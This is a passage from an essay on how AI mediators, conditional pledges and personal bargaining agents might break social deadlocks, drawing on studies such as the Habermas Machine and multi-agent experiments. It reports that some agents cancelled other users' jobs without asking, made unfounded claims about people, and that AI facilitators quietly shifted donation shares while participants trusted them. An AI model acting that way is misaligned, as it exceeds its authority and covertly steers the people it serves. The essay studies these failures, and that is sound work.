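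If the boss rewards late replies, a person who keeps answering after the others have stopped gets 6 rather than 5, so the pledge also needs a penalty. If each signer put down a deposit worth 2 and lost it by answering at night, cheating would yield only 4. But a colleague could still refuse to sign and keep answering while the others stop. Signing raises that person's payoff by 3 if exactly seven others sign, because the pledge would otherwise fail, and lowers it by 1 if eight or nine do. Someone who thinks each of the others is 80% likely to sign should therefore sign, but someone who puts the chance at 90% should stay out. If all ten must sign, nobody gains by staying out, but one person can block the change by refusing.

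The essay *Building Political Superintelligence* suggests conditional promises for AI companies, whose situation is similar. A company could promise to accept outside review, with power to halt its work, if its competitors do too. This would remove the disadvantage of going first, but somebody would still have to check that every company kept its promise.

### Agents that bargain for their users

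When a change benefits most people but hurts a few, negotiating and paying compensation can cost more than the change is worth. Suppose new water pipes under a shopping street, like those in Fukuyama's city, are worth $400,000 to the residents, but the digging will cost 50 shops $1,000 each and another 50 shops $5,000 each. A flat payment would have to be $5,000 per shop to satisfy them all, for a total of $500,000, which is more than the pipes are worth. Paying each shop only what it loses would take $300,000, but if settling each claim used $2,000 of lawyers' time, the total would also be $500,000. If AI agents could settle each claim for $10, the total would be $301,000 and the work could go ahead.

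Even if bargaining takes little time or effort, shops still have reasons to bargain hard. A shop that will lose $1,000 would like to claim $5,000, and a good agent might make the claim convincing. If every shop has to consent, the last one to sign can demand most of the remaining $99,000. The city could check claims against sales records, or start digging once 90% of the shops had agreed, but both require some authority over the shops.

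Agents would also save their users time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An agent could do this for them if it represented them faithfully. *Building Political Superintelligence* gives several reasons for doubt. Agents' stated values can shift as they work, and small changes in the wording of a proposal easily reversed an AI's advice on shareholder votes. The company that makes the underlying model also controls the agent, which creates a conflict of interest when a user wants to complain about that company. When the essay's author asked agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done.

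The three kinds of help suit different causes of persistence.

| | Private mediator | Conditional commitment | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure | Helps people choose between alternatives | Removes the risk of going first | Makes the details cheaper to arrange |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Can report the group's true opinions without names | Reveals support once enough people sign | Helps only if users let it share their views |
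| Collective action problem | Can propose rules but not enforce them | Works if breaking the promise has a penalty | Can negotiate penalties that somebody else must enforce |
| Vested interest | Can find a price, if there is one | Little direct help, since the losers won't sign | Makes compensation affordable |

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test of an AI mediator used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tried it on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate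 an election and showed the group the winning drafts. The members ranked these, criticised the favourite, and then ranked a revised set.

In 75 groups, the researchers also asked one randomly chosen member to write a competing statement, with a bonus if the others liked it best. The others preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, and participants tended to favour longer ones, but they still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers adjusted for length.

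People's own positions moved closer together too. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average after mediation. In the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But those members did not talk to one another, so the comparison cannot show that the machine works better than a conversation. Views converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the private procedure may explain more of the convergence than the AI does.

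The machine gave minority opinions at least as much weight as the minority's share of the group. People in the minority made up 29% of the groups that disagreed, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. This is good evidence that AI can help people find wording they can all accept, but nobody in these groups had to give anything up or carry out what the statement proposed.

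Critics have questioned both the system's aim of consensus and participants' trust in it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not want discussion to aim at consensus. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's concern that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand it. People chose its ranking method and tuned its models, and other choices might have produced different statements. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

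### Live discussions and disputes

AI has had less success in live discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a real donation budget among charities. They had five minutes to talk, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went. An AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one, mainly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive. Neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

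The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where this steering occurred, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that a mediator is neutral. To test neutrality, a group would have to compare the decisions of many groups with and without the mediator, as Parisi and colleagues did.

Disputes are harder still, because the two sides may be angry. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, with an AI playing the buyer. The talks broke down in 47% of cases with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with an untrained human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance, so an AI mediator may not stop people from walking out. It did suggest trade-offs,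 such as a refund in return for the jersey and a fairer review, at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. There were signs that this led to better deals when the two sides cared about different things.

### One agent for everyone or one each

A mediator deals with the whole group, whereas personal agents have to deal with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios in which several users shared something scarce. In some runs one agent served all the users, and in others each user had an agent that could message the other agents. These are the results for one leading model, Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

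| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar, with each patient's facts given in one call | 83% | 71% |
| A clinic's calendar, with the facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or booked trips together. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and a single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did.

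The teams failed in ways office workers would recognise. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of one model's agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Some models' agents cancelled other users' jobs without asking. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often not received it before paying. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs in this setting, an agent also made an unfounded claim about a person.

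Better rules fixed much of the problem. When the researchers added a team leader and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent. In the clinic, stricter instructions for every agent raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Blocking payment until the paying agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed orders, compared with 46% when the researchers just ran them again. A group may therefore not need to share one agent if its members' agents all follow a good procedure.

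No users in the scenarios distrusted the shared agent or suspected it of favouring someone, though such doubts are a common reason people want their own agent. The scenarios were also not designed to test compensating people who lose from a change, so they are only weak evidence about that kind of bargaining.

### When a little randomness helps

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choice when they have the same information, which is a disadvantage when they need to spread out. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they divided themselves well between resources. Without numbers, groups running the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average and groups running Gemini completed 5.0. Giving each agent a different number raised both averages to 7.25. Giving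 all nine agents the same number helped Gemini groups much less and made Sol's results worse. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

Groups of people can get stuck for a related reason. Suppose four teams, A, B, C and D, sit in a row, and neighbouring teams must not hold noisy meetings on the same day. A and D meet on Monday, while B and C both meet on Tuesday and disturb each other. If B moves to Monday it will disturb A instead, and if C moves it will disturb D, so neither has a reason to move. But if B moves at random, A can then solve the problem by switching to Tuesday.

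Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis reported in 2017 that simple bots acting with some randomness helped groups of people solve a coordination task. The bots could help without understanding the whole problem, because their random moves gave the people around them new opportunities.

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports a later experiment with bots in a collective action problem. In it, 1,024 people in 64 networks played a game in which each could contribute to the common good or hold back. Cooperation in such games usually declines, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots, using only local information, intervened in people's choice of partners. Contributing becomes more attractive if people can lose partners by holding back. However, the researchers had given the bots the power to intervene, and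 villagers cannot change neighbours as easily as players can change partners.

### Why one planner may not be enough

These bots did not have to predict what the whole group would do, but a system that tried to design the best arrangement for a society would. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that no amount of capability makes this a sound approach. Standard methods train an AI system as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, meaning that the probability *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) that action *a* turns situation *s* into situation *s*′ does not depend on the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. Once people, companies and other AI systems can observe the policy and adapt to it, these probabilities change whenever the policy does.

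In the paper's opening example, competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and one Friday evening hundreds of people cannot get a meal while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants. Every system has done what its owner wanted. But whether people eat depends on how all the systems respond to one another, so no single system can secure a good outcome by optimising alone.

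Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a very clever system could predict these responses, because there are no past data on a world that contains the new system, the number of possible combined responses is enormous, and people react to predictions about themselves. They add that even a perfect forecast would not give the system the right to impose its plan. People who had no say in an arrangement may resist or withdraw from it.

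People's reactions to a prediction can make it come true or prove it false. If the ten colleagues trust a forecast that they will all stop answering at night, each has a reason to stop, and the forecast comes true. If the boss rewards late replies, the same forecast gives each a reason to keep answering, and it proves false. The argument about people reacting to predictions is therefore much more convincing for collective action problems and conflicts of interest than for pure coordination failures, where a trusted prediction can be the solution.

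A defender of Alexander's gardener could object that many interacting systems fail in more ways than a single well-designed one. The results of Paliskara and colleagues partly support this objection. Trivedi and colleagues answer that a single system would still have to act among people and institutions that adapt to it, and that nothing would correct it if its goals were slightly wrong. They want researchers to design institutions along with AI systems. The leaders and procedures that repaired the teams in *Worse Together* are small examples of such institutions. Trivedi and colleagues offer arguments but no experiment, so it is still uncertain how much could be achieved through better prediction.

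### From an agreed text to a changed habit

In the early 2000s, many Americans thought the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, recount how public consultations led to a new formula that doctors and patient groups praised, though the process took twenty years. They suggest that a thousand people could instead begin at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and that an AI mediator could combine their statements in stages. This might save years when an organisation can apply the result by changing a formula, as with kidneys, but when the agreement is to give up a custom, every family has to apply it at home.

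A joint statement may be enough to end a coordination failure, but in a collective action problem somebody also has to detect violations and collect the deposits. An AI system could detect violations, but people willing to tell an AI mediator their opinions might not want it to monitor what they do.

The 2026 paper also discusses whether people would take part in good faith if the result had political consequences. The Habermas Machine relies on people to state their opinions sincerely. Someone who learned how it worked could pretend to hold an extreme view to pull the group's statement in that direction. The participants in the experiments had little to gain by this, but a union or a water company might gain a lot.

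Both sides would also want to know who controls the mediator. An employer who pays for the system could ask for small adjustments that nobody in the room would notice, just as Parisi's participants seem not to have noticed the steering. The two sides could run mediators from different companies and consider only the deals both systems proposed. This would protect them against one dishonest supplier, but not against a bias the systems shared.

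Someone with a vested interest may refuse to bargain. A manager who can block the change keeps the late replies by staying away from the talks, and may suspect that an honest mediator would expose how weak the case for them is. The colleagues can change the manager's incentives if eight of them first sign a conditional pledge to stop sending them, since eight people are harder to punish than one. A manager who expects to lose the late replies anyway would do better to accept a payment of 5 than to get nothing. But this works only if the manager needs the eight too much to dismiss them all, and armed water sellers would have less to fear from a pledge.
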